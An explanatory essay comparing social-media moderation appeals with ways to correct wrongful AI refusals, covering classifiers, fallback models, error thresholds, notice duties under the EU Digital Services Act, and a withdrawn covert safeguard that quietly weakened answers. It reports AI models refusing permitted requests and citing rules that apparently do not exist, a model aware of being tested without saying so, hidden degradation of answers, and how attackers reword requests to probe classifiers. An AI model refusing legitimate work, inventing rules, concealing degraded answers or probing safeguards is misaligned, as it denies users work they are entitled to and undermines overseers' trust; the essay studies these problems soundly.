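# Platform appeals and reinstatement as a guide to correcting wrongful AI refusals

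## Wrongful removals and wrongful refusals

Content moderation means deciding which posts to keep on an online platform such as Facebook, Instagram or YouTube and which to remove. Large platforms make millions of these decisions every day and get many of them wrong, so they have developed ways to find and undo their mistakes, including messages that tell people why a post was removed, appeals, review bodies outside the company, and published error figures. AI assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini make a similar kind of mistake when a user makes a legitimate request and the assistant declines, a filter cuts it off, or a weaker model takes over. AI developers have far fewer ways to correct these mistakes.

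When an AI assistant refuses, blocks or downgrades a request it should have answered in full, the mistake is usually called a wrongful refusal or an over-refusal. How much we can learn about it from platforms' experience with wrongful removals depends on how similar the two mistakes are. Judging that requires following a post and a request through the systems that handle them.

### What happens to a post

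When someone uploads a photo to Instagram, an automated scanner may flag it or another user may report it. If the scanner or a human reviewer finds that the photo breaks the rules of Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, Meta removes it. Meta says its technology finds and removes the vast majority of rule-breaking content before anyone reports it, and that more than 15,000 human reviewers work alongside the technology in over 80 languages. Meta can also show a post to fewer people or put a warning over it, and it can count "strikes" against an account, restrict the account and eventually disable it.

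The platform then sends the user notice of its decision and the ground for it. The user can accept the decision or appeal, which means asking for another review. In the process Meta describes, the photo stays hidden while a reviewer examines it afresh. If that reviewer agrees with the removal, the appeal ends. If not, another reviewer makes the final decision. Reversing a removal on appeal therefore takes two reviewers, while one is enough to uphold it.

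Reinstatement means restoring a removed post or a banned account. According to Meta's *Restored content*, when the company has mistakenly removed many copies of the same post, one person's appeal is enough to restore all of them. Meta also restores some posts that nobody appealed, after finding its own error. A restored post is unchanged, but its owner has lost the time it was hidden.

### Where a request can stop

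A request to an assistant usually takes seconds or minutes from start to finish, and something can stop it at any of three points.

The earliest is an input safety classifier, a separate automated system (usually a smaller AI model) that screens what goes into the main model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs such classifiers on every request to its Fable models, the first of which it launched in June 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says they screen for offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology, and some kinds of work on building large language models, the systems that underlie AI assistants. The classifiers also screen everything the model reads along with the request, such as stored memory, attached files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

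What happens to a flagged request depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, the system usually sends it to a fallback, a less capable Opus model that answers instead. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. Companies that build products on Claude through its programming interface (API) get a fallback only if they have set one up. Otherwise their software receives an empty answer marked as a refusal. In Anthropic's example for developers, the refusal includes the category "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. A few requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no fallback in any product.

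If the input passes, the model itself may still decline, because developers train it to refuse some requests. El Touny (2026) explains in *Silenced by Design* that they show the model examples of good responses, then have people or other models rank pairs of answers, and the model shifts towards the kind that ranked higher. El Touny also passes on a distinction between things a model *should not* do, for reasons of law, privacy or harm, and things it *cannot* do, because it lacks a skill or a file. The concern here is with "should not" refusals, since an assistant that cannot draw wrongs no one by saying so. A refusal that the model writes carries no code or category, so to the surrounding software it looks like any other answer.

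A classifier can screen the text as the model produces it and cut it off midway, which leaves the user with only part of a reply, and Anthropic bills for that part.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a procedure for account penalties and appeals that resembles those of social networks. OpenAI uses automated systems, user reports and human review to find content that breaks its policies, and it may then warn a user or limit or terminate the user's access. It "may notify" the user of its reasons. The user can appeal by email, and if the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the penalty. Its list of enforcement actions does not include refusing a single request.

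Side by side, the two paths look like this:

| | A post on a platform | A request to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a check | Automated scanning or another user's report | The request itself |
| What decides | A scanner or a human reviewer | A classifier on the input, the model, or a filter on the output |
| What the user can lose | The post, its reach, or the account | The answer, some of its quality, or the account |
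| What the user can do next | Appeal to another reviewer | Rephrase, retry or send feedback; appeal against an account penalty |

A banned ChatGPT user is therefore in much the same position as a banned Facebook user, but refusing a user's question without banning them is a different and newer problem.

### Partial refusals

Reduced reach has a counterpart on the assistant's side too, because an assistant can give a person less than they asked for without refusing.

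When a weaker model answers a question that was blocked for a stronger one, how much the user loses depends on the question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the results of the testing firm Vals AI running Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 percent when the older Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56 percent when every blocked question counted as a failure. The weaker model thus recovered most of what was lost to the classifiers. That is reassuring for exam questions, but people mostly want the stronger model for work that the weaker one does badly. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it carried out alone, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent on those where Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks,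 so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

A user can at least object to a visible switch, but Anthropic originally planned something less visible for requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the document released with Fable 5, in which the company described measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for such requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* adds that, by Anthropic's own account, users would not see the loss of quality. After about a day of angry reaction, the company dropped the secrecy and adopted an open fallback. Had the original plan gone ahead, an appeals system could not have helped, because the people affected would not have known there was anything to appeal.

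Evasive answers are harder to classify. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, studied ten models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Models sometimes gave a balanced survey of both sides when asked for a yes-or-no opinion, or verse with no criticism in it when asked for satirical verse, and the study counted both as refusals. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a model to sort answers into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. It counts a reply that offers alternatives without addressing the request as a refusal. But it counts a partial answer to a harmless question as a success, equal to a full one, which is too generous if the user was entitled to the whole answer.

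Nobody can call a partial answer wrongful without some view of what the user should have received, and for many requests no one has written that down. In one of El Touny's examples, a learner asked Gemini to complete an assignment. Gemini offered to explain the task, improve the readability and suggest references, but would not do the work. El Touny, as an educator, found this sensible, though the learner may well have disagreed.

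### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A system that decides which posts or requests are permitted can treat a permitted one as forbidden, which is a false positive, or let a forbidden one through, which is a false negative. Many classifiers give each item a score, roughly the likelihood that it is forbidden, and the company picks the threshold at which the system acts.

Take ten requests, seven of them harmless and three harmful. A classifier gives the harmless ones scores of 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 75 out of 100, and the harmful ones 55, 70 and 95. This is a decent classifier, since the harmful requests mostly score higher. But the two groups overlap, and the company still has to choose where to start blocking:

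| Block at this score or above | Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | Harmful requests missed (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 2 |
| 65 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 25 | 4 | 0 |

No threshold sorts all ten requests correctly, because the harmless request at 75 scores higher than two of the harmful ones. As the threshold drops from 80 to 50, each step blocks one more harmful request but also one more harmless one. Only a classifier that separates the two groups' scores more widely can reduce both kinds of error together.

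Among these ten requests, the threshold of 25 in the bottom row blocks two more harmless requests and catches no more harmful ones. A company might still choose it because the threshold will also apply to future requests. Someone may word a harmful request so carefully that it scores 35, and a threshold of 25 would catch it. Requests that a developer blocks for this reason, knowing that they are probably harmless, make up its safety margin.

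Where to put the line depends on how much harm each error does. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a tool that stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding assistants. The tool blocks whenever it is in doubt, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". It also blocks when there has been no judgement, for instance when the network fails or the classifier takes longer than ten seconds to respond. This seems right for a leak of passwords, but treating a false alarm as a mere inconvenience would need more defence if the person blocked were a doctor.

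A company can also treat doubtful cases differently from clear ones. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) outputs its confidence along with its verdict, so an application can automatically block an obvious request for hacking help and send a less certain one to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. This extra step delays the response. A removed post can wait in a queue for a day, but someone talking to an assistant would probably give up.

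Some evidence suggests that errors cluster near the line. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested a method for making three models refuse harmful prompts in languages with little training data. The harmful prompts that the models still answered lay closer to the classifier's boundary than those the method had fixed. The harmless prompts that the models newly refused also lay closer to it than those they still answered. The threshold does not explain every error, because in one of the models most of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had correctly marked as harmful and the model had answered anyway.

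Meta has tried requiring more confidence before removing content, on a very large scale. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content", according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that by the end of March 2025 it had cut mistakes in the United States by half. Over the same period, by Meta's measure of how common such content is, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributes the first increase to a burst of sharing in March and the second partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

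The trade-off did appear, but on these figures the harm was small compared with the benefit. Meta also switched off its least accurate systems and gave others more information to work with, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the threshold. An AI developer also might not get as favorable a trade-off. A few more insulting comments are tolerable if fewer posts are removed by mistake, but a developer that fears helping someone build a biological weapon will view even one more false negative quite differently.

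### What "wrongful" can mean

People who complain about a wrongful removal or refusal can have any of three things in mind, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes a sound rule permits an item, but the system or the reviewer misapplies it. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* describes how Meta mistakenly removed, and later reinstated, a post that mentioned Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Software can make such errors in large numbers. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms.

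**Some wrongful decisions come from a bad or unwritten rule** that the system follows exactly. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The word has several meanings, and the Oversight Board found the approach overly broad. According to Meta's summary, the Board recommended removing such posts only if they also contained signs of violence or broke another rule. Under the old rule, a moderator who removed a neutral news report for using the word this way had made no mistake by the company's standards. A language model can also learn a pattern of refusing from its training that amounts to a rule, though nobody adopted it.

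Some wrongful refusals come from a safety margin. The developer agrees that the request is probably harmless but blocks it because its classifier cannot reliably distinguish such requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a band of content that is very likely benign but that the company's classifier blocks "out of an abundance of caution". Calling these blocks wrongful is a little odd, since the policy may be right overall. But the person whose question falls in the band has done nothing wrong and gets a worse answer because of a precaution against somebody else. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, which fits the definition above, but the term groups blocks that the company foresaw and accepted with accidental ones.

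In an appeal of the kind Meta offers, a reviewer decides whether a post broke the existing rules. The appeal can therefore correct a misapplied rule but, on its own, little else. A conscientious reviewer will uphold a decision that correctly applies a bad rule. The "shaheed" rule came under scrutiny outside the appeals process, when Meta asked the Board for an opinion on the policy itself. If a block is part of a safety margin, the reviewer may agree with the whole complaint and still find that the system worked as intended.

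### Four cases

The blocked greeting is the easiest case. In June 2026 The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He said a classifier moved almost every session from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at the first turn, including one that contained only the word "hello!". No rule forbids greetings, so this was a misapplied rule, and any reviewer would reverse it immediately. But the reviewer would need to see more than the greeting, because the classifiers also screen memory and files. A disease modeller's account might well hold material about pathogens, which would explain why the problem recurred across sessions, though this is only a guess. A reviewer who saw only "hello!" could declare the block a mistake without learning its cause, and the next session would probably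 be blocked too.

Now take a biology student who asked Fable 5 a textbook question in its first week. Anthropic told its customers at launch that the model would fall back "on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity", so that everyone else could have it sooner, and an Anthropic executive acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that some benign requests would be blocked at first. Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" and got the downgrade. This is a safety margin, and a very wide one. The student could not win an appeal without the reviewer setting the policy aside. And a reviewer who did that for everyone with an innocent-looking question would undo the margin one request at a time, since, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The student's real complaint is about where the line runs. (A day later the same question about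 protein got a normal answer, so either Anthropic had already moved the line or the classifier had not been applying it consistently.)

In the Oversight Board's study, researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer criticising the King of Thailand, and the model replied that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", the Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. The researchers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply. They had also turned off the cloud providers' extra content filters, so the refusal seems to have come from the model itself. The cause looks like a bad rule, quite possibly an unwritten one. Some models in the study explained their refusals by citing policies that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. One cited a ban on criticising named world leaders but did not apply it to Donald Trump.

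An appeal could perhaps fix this if the developer had a written policy that allowed political criticism. A reviewer could then check the refusal against the policy and conclude that the model had misapplied it. Without one, the reviewer would have only a personal opinion about what the model ought to do, and two reviewers might easily disagree.

The hardest case is a hospital nurse who asks Fable at what dose a common painkiller becomes toxic. When the model launched, a block would have belonged to the same wide margin that caught the student. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks, but toxicology remained on the list of subjects that fall back to a weaker model. The nurse's question is both a clinical question and a toxicology question. If Anthropic meant to let such questions through, a block today misapplies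 the rule, and an appeal could correct it. If it meant "toxicology" to cover overdoses on a ward, the classifier has followed its rule, and the nurse's disagreement is with the rule. If it considers the question harmless but blocks it for being too close to questions about poisoning someone, the block belongs to what remains of the margin. In all three cases, the nurse sees the same message saying that the model has switched.

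## Notice and reasons

The nurse at least knows that the AI refused, and can rephrase the question, complain, or look the dose up elsewhere. Someone who gets a weakened answer without being told will probably do none of these things. Notice has to come before every other remedy because people can't contest a decision they don't know about. A company that hides its decisions will also receive no appeals against them, and may take the lack of appeals as a sign that it makes no mistakes.

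With full notice, a user learns that the company made a decision, what it decided, and why. Shadow banning, which means showing someone's posts to fewer people without telling them, leaves out all three. The user still sees the post as normal and may assume that it got no replies because people didn't like it. A refusal without an explanation leaves out only the reason. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which collects the views of moderation experts, one participant complained that TikTok's notice amounts to "This content was removed because of a Community Guidelines violation", plus an appeal button. TikTok has many guidelines, so the user has to appeal without knowing what to argue. A user whose AI assistant writes only "I can't help with that" has the same problem, because they can't tell whether the assistant misapplied a rule, followed a bad rule, or refused a probably harmless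 request to leave a safety margin.

### What platforms have to tell users

In the European Union, notice is a legal duty. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online intermediaries, applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply. When such a company restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms, it must send the user a "statement of reasons". The duty covers demotion as well as removal, so it rules out ordinary shadow banning, and it extends to suspended payments and closed accounts. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints the article, under which a statement must contain at least:

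- what the company did and, where relevant, in which territory and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances it relied on;
- whether automated means found the content or played a part in the decision;
- the law or contract term in question, and why the content falls foul of it;
- how the user can challenge the decision, inside the company, before an outside dispute body or in court.

The statement must also be specific enough for the user to pursue those remedies effectively. TikTok's notice, as the expert described it, would probably not meet this requirement. A company does not have to provide a statement if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam. Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

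The Oversight Board had pressed Meta on one of these points before the DSA became law. In the case of the Instagram post about Abdullah Öcalan, it recommended that Meta tell users whether a removal followed a government request, a breach of Meta's Community Standards, or a government's claim that the post broke national law. Users need to know this to decide what to do next, since a complaint about a government's request belongs at least partly with the government. Meta responded by adding detail to its notices about posts it restricts under local law.

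To measure the change, Meta took the posts it had removed under its Community Standards in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, and counted how often it had successfully notified the user:

| | Removals eligible for notice | Share with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, early 2024 | over 1.1 billion | over 81% |
| Facebook, early 2025 | over 790 million | over 90% |
| Instagram, early 2024 | over 161 million | over 79% |
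| Instagram, early 2025 | over 169 million | over 95% |

On Facebook, removals without notice fell from roughly 200 million in a quarter to roughly 80 million. Meta credits this improvement partly to the Board and partly to regulation. But the count excludes removals that Meta considers ineligible for notice, such as spam and phishing. It also can't be used to check whether Meta did what the Board had asked, because Meta did not separate Community Standards removals that began with a government request from those that began with a user's report. The share of removals with notice could have risen from 81 to 90 percent without any more users learning that a government was involved. For posts restricted under local law, Meta reports notifying nearly 100 percent of users in early 2025 but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

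### What explanations did on Reddit

It is harder to tell whether giving a reason in a notice helps. The best evidence comes from Reddit, where each community's moderators remove posts and only sometimes explain why.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted explanations for post removals by topic and used regression models to relate them to users' later behavior. Explanations were associated with lower odds that a user's future posts would be removed. They also found that explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. This is encouraging for AI developers, who could hardly have a person write a reason for every refusal.

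The study was observational, however. Moderators chose when to explain, and they may have explained more often to people who seemed willing to learn. A regression can adjust only for recorded differences. The UF Warrington College of Business reports similar results from a later study of about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. Removals were associated with fewer later violations, and the association was stronger when users received explanations.

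Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, complicate the picture. They analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, and found again that bots did well. Users were more likely to comply after a bot's message than after one from a human moderator's personal account or a shared team account, and less likely to cut back on posting. But elaborate explanations, which lowered resistance in routine cases, could backfire when the violation was serious. (This finding is shakier, since only 33 of the 480 effects of wording that they tested survived a correction for the number of tests.)

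Zhou and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether people who stay after an explanation have accepted the rule or learned to evade it. Their own measure can't settle this because it treats users as compliant if they neither post much less nor keep getting moderated, which would include skilled evaders.

This kind of evidence is also less useful for wrongful refusals. Most posts that Reddit's moderators remove presumably did break a rule, so fewer later removals are good news. But a person whom a classifier blocked by mistake had nothing to learn. If the nurse reads that toxicology triggers the switch and stops asking about overdoses, the number of blocks will fall even though the classifier still makes the same error.

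A wrongly blocked person needs a reason that explains the decision well enough for them to contest it. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Of these users, 37 percent did not understand why their post was removed, and only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair. That has some value, but a persuasive explanation could also make a wrong decision seem fair.

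### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic's safeguard in Fable 5 shows how missing notice affects users. It weakened answers on frontier AI development without telling the people who received them, and Anthropic abandoned it after about a day of protest. The company had described the safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page safety disclosure released with the model on June 9, 2026. The original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced but Willison preserves, covered subjects such as the infrastructure for training large models and the design of AI chips.

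Anthropic named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small number of the model's parameters to change its behaviour. With any of these, the user would see what looked like an ordinary answer from Fable 5.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

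Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard to anyone who read far enough into the system card, but it did not tell users when the safeguard was applied to them. The general disclosure arguably made things worse for the other 99.97 percent, because every engineer who got a poor answer about training code now had a reason to suspect sabotage and no way to check. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. A user would have had trouble telling such failures from the model's ordinary mistakes.

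The reaction was immediate. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections from people who disagree about much else:

- Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion".
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".
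- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, pointed to people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease and would get worse help with the AI part.

Notice addresses only some of these objections. Howard and Neyshabur objected to the restriction itself, which would be just as strict if everyone could see it. Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. In his newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to run the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, though he found them frustrating, and asked why AI research did not get the same kind of classifier.

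On June 10, Anthropic announced the visible fallback and promised API customers a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson said, "You will see this every time it happens" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The company apologised for the secrecy but kept the restriction, defending it partly on national security grounds. Lambert added a note to his post that praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

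When Anthropic reversed its decision, it explained why it had first chosen hidden safeguards (Willison, 2026). "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could ship the model quickly with very few false positives. Goldman reports Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

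If Anthropic is right, giving users notice leads to more wrongful refusals, but it still seems worthwhile. Someone whom the classifier moves to Opus by mistake gets an answer, knows which model wrote it, and can complain. While the safeguard was hidden, nobody outside the company could have tested Anthropic's claim of very few false positives.

### What users see now

Users of Claude's apps see a notice and label after a switch, and can now also choose what happens when a request is blocked. According to Anthropic, if a user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. The user can then edit the message and try Fable again, or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather reword a question than accept a worse answer. Switching back to Fable after a fallback works less well, because the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger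 the classifier again.

API customers receive more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five category codes: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm", "reasoning_extraction" for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and "general_harms" for other named harms. Some refusals fit no named category and come without a code or an explanation. If the customer has set up a fallback, the response includes a marker naming the model that declined, the category, and the model that took over. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker fallback model. Those answers carry no marker, so the customer's software has to check the name of the model that answered.

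Anthropic used to offer much less. *串流拒絕*, an earlier Chinese-language page of its documentation, describes a refusal signal with no message and tells customers to write their own message.

Even the better signal goes to the customer's software, and the customer decides what to pass on. A hospital that built a drug-information tool on Claude could show a nurse the category and the explanation, or it could show only "Something went wrong", in which case the nurse would try again later.

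OpenAI's notices have a different weakness, which is that they can give the wrong reason for a check. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a message that begins "This request requires additional safety checks" and offers a retry with a faster but less capable model. If the check fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling the user. A run of earlier requests that looked risky can also trigger the checks, which may then apply for a time to everything the person asks. A security engineer planning a holiday could therefore be told that "this request" needs checks when the cause is the past week's work. Some older versions of the product show "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which is more alarming but more accurate in this situation.

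OpenAI has also had a gap in notice. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company rerouted suspicious requests from the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. At that point, only a test version of its command-line tool told users about the switch, and OpenAI expected to add the message to its other products within days. Users rerouted in the meantime would hardly have noticed the difference. The gap seems to have occurred because the software was late, and OpenAI did not set out to hide anything.

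Of the items in an Article 17 statement, all these notices cover what happened most fully and the facts behind it least fully. Neither company describes a notice that identifies the sentence, file or stored memory that triggered the classifier.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

When the model itself declines a request, there is no reason code, and the user gets only the explanation the model writes. That explanation may be wrong even if it is fluent and polite.

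A language model generates both its refusal and its explanation as text that fits what came before. It was trained on many refusals together with the reasons people give for them, so it can supply a fitting reason when it declines a request. But nothing in the process checks that this reason is what led it to decline. If models write reasons this way, we should expect cases like those in the Oversight Board's study, where some chatbots cited policies that apparently did not exist.

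Anthropic's research on the model behind Fable 5 gives some indirect support. In welfare tests, Anthropic found the model unusually sceptical of its own reports about itself. It repeatedly asked researchers to check them against evidence of its internal states, though this request is itself a self-report and so proves little. Anthropic's finding that the model was often aware of being tested without saying so is stronger evidence. Neither result concerns refusals, but if a model can leave out something it has registered about its situation, its account of why it declined may also be incomplete.

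A user can test a stated reason by removing the cause it names and seeing whether the model still refuses. Suppose a model declines to write a satirical poem about a king and cites a law against insulting the monarchy. The user could then ask for the same poem about the president of a country with no such law. If the model still declines, the law was at most part of the reason. The test needs several attempts because a model's answers vary, and few users will bother, but a developer could run it thousands of times.

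A code from a classifier is more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because it comes from the system that made the decision. If the code is "bio", the biology classifier fired. But the code is crude, and Anthropic's sample explanation for "cyber", that the request "could enable cyber harm", adds almost nothing to it. Neither shows why a particular request scored so high.

Mike Famulare, a disease modeller, was switched to Opus after writing "hello!" If he had asked the model why, it might have offered a plausible theory about greetings. The code "bio" would have been less detailed, but it would have suggested that the trigger was something else the classifier had read. A notice identifying his stored memory as the trigger, if it was, would have been better still. Anthropic could find the source by rerunning the classifier with the message, the memory and the files removed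 one at a time. This would take some computing power, but it would be needed only for blocked requests, and perhaps only when a user asked.

A model can explain in plain language what a rule is for and how to ask a question that complies with it, and the Reddit studies suggest that such automated explanations can work. But a user who wants to contest a decision needs the code. A notice could include both, as long as it made clear that the code was the record of the decision and the explanation was the model's commentary.

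### Reasons that help people evade the rule

Anthropic's point about probing also applies to giving reasons. An attacker can send many versions of a dangerous request, see which ones the classifier blocks, and reword them until one gets through. Every detail the notice gives about why a request was blocked makes this easier.

Some details in a notice help attackers far more than others. Suppose a classifier blocks at a score of 50, and an attacker's request scores 95. If the notice gave the score, the attacker could see one rewording lower it to 80 and another to 65, and keep going in that direction. If it gave only the category, all three attempts would produce the same notice. Someone who asks for malware also learns very little from the word "cyber". Most of what an attacker gains comes from knowing that a block occurred, and the only way to hide that is to do what Anthropic tried in June.

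So the objection is a good reason not to publish scores or highlight the exact words that triggered a block, but a weak reason not to name the category. Naming the source, such as a stored memory or an attached file, falls in between, because it would help an attacker who hides instructions in files, but probably less than it would help the many people who don't know that the classifier reads their files.

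Developers can also make probing expensive. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, frontier-development and reasoning-extraction classifiers block before the model has written anything. It charges only in categories where, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives. But a biologist whom the classifier blocks by mistake still pays for the refusal and, if a weaker model answers as a fallback, for that answer too.

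Platforms face the same difficulty with spammers, so the DSA exempts spam from the duty to give reasons. An AI developer could similarly withhold details from accounts that send hundreds of variations on one blocked request, while still giving reasons to a nurse who asks one question about a painkiller.

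## Appeals to the company that made the decision

A nurse who knows that toxicology triggered the switch to a weaker model has a basis for challenging the switch, but still needs someone to hear the challenge. The obvious candidate is the company that made the decision. In an internal appeal, the user asks the company to review a particular decision, someone there has the power to reverse it, and the user gets an answer.

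Most of what people do after a block doesn't amount to an appeal. Retrying a request produces a new decision from the same system, and nobody examines the old one. Pressing a thumbs-down button gives the developer information that may improve a later model, but the refusal stands and the user gets no reply. A customer-service agent does reply, but may have no authority over moderation and can then only explain where to send an appeal.

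### What EU law requires

Article 20 of the EU's DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to offer an internal complaint system that is electronic, free and easy to use. People can complain if the platform has removed or demoted their post, suspended their account or stopped them earning money from their content. People who reported somebody else's post can also complain, including when the platform decided to leave it up.

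Users have at least six months to appeal, counted from the day the platform informs them of the decision. If the platform hides the decision, the six months do not begin.

The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". If a complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Either way, it must give the user a reasoned answer and mention the other routes open to them, such as an outside dispute body.

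The last paragraph of the article bars a platform from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means" and puts the decisions under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff". This is looser than it may sound. It doesn't say that a person must read each complaint from beginning to end, and an employee who spent the day approving a program's recommendations at a few seconds each would arguably satisfy the wording. (A regulator could still object that this isn't diligent.)

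Article 20 also applies to fewer companies than the duty to give reasons, because it covers only online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread users' content to the public. Small companies are exempt unless they run one of the very large platforms.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

Users make heavy use of the system. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of their own decisions, or 39.1 percent. The average hides enormous differences:

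| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

Google Search matters most here because it received more complaints than any other service and reported no outcomes. The overall reversal rate would be 28 percent if Google had rejected every complaint and 56 percent if it had granted them all. The 39 percent rate therefore covers only the platforms that disclosed outcomes, and we can't say much about the rate across all platforms.

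The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure, with platforms reversing 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed since the law began to apply. That figure covers a longer period than Maynard's, so the two don't conflict. Both rely on the platforms' own reports, and services differ in what they count as a complaint.

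By either count, platforms have reversed tens of millions of decisions on appeal. Most of those decisions probably concerned the companies' own rules, since the Commission also reports that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced terms and conditions. In that respect they are fairly similar to an assistant's refusals, which also mostly apply a developer's policy.

The rates at the marketplaces may be very high because a seller whose listing disappears can often settle the matter by sending a missing certificate or correcting a description. The reviewer then has information that the first system lacked. This is a guess, but it fits what happened at YouTube in 2020.

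### YouTube's experiment with automation

When the Covid-19 pandemic sent YouTube's reviewers home, the company had to choose between removing fewer videos and using machines to remove more. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to "cast a wider net", knowing that this would take down some permitted videos. It accepted the most errors in enforcing its policies on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

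Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) gives the totals for removals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives those for appeals. The two rates at the bottom follow from them:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
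| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeal rate | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |

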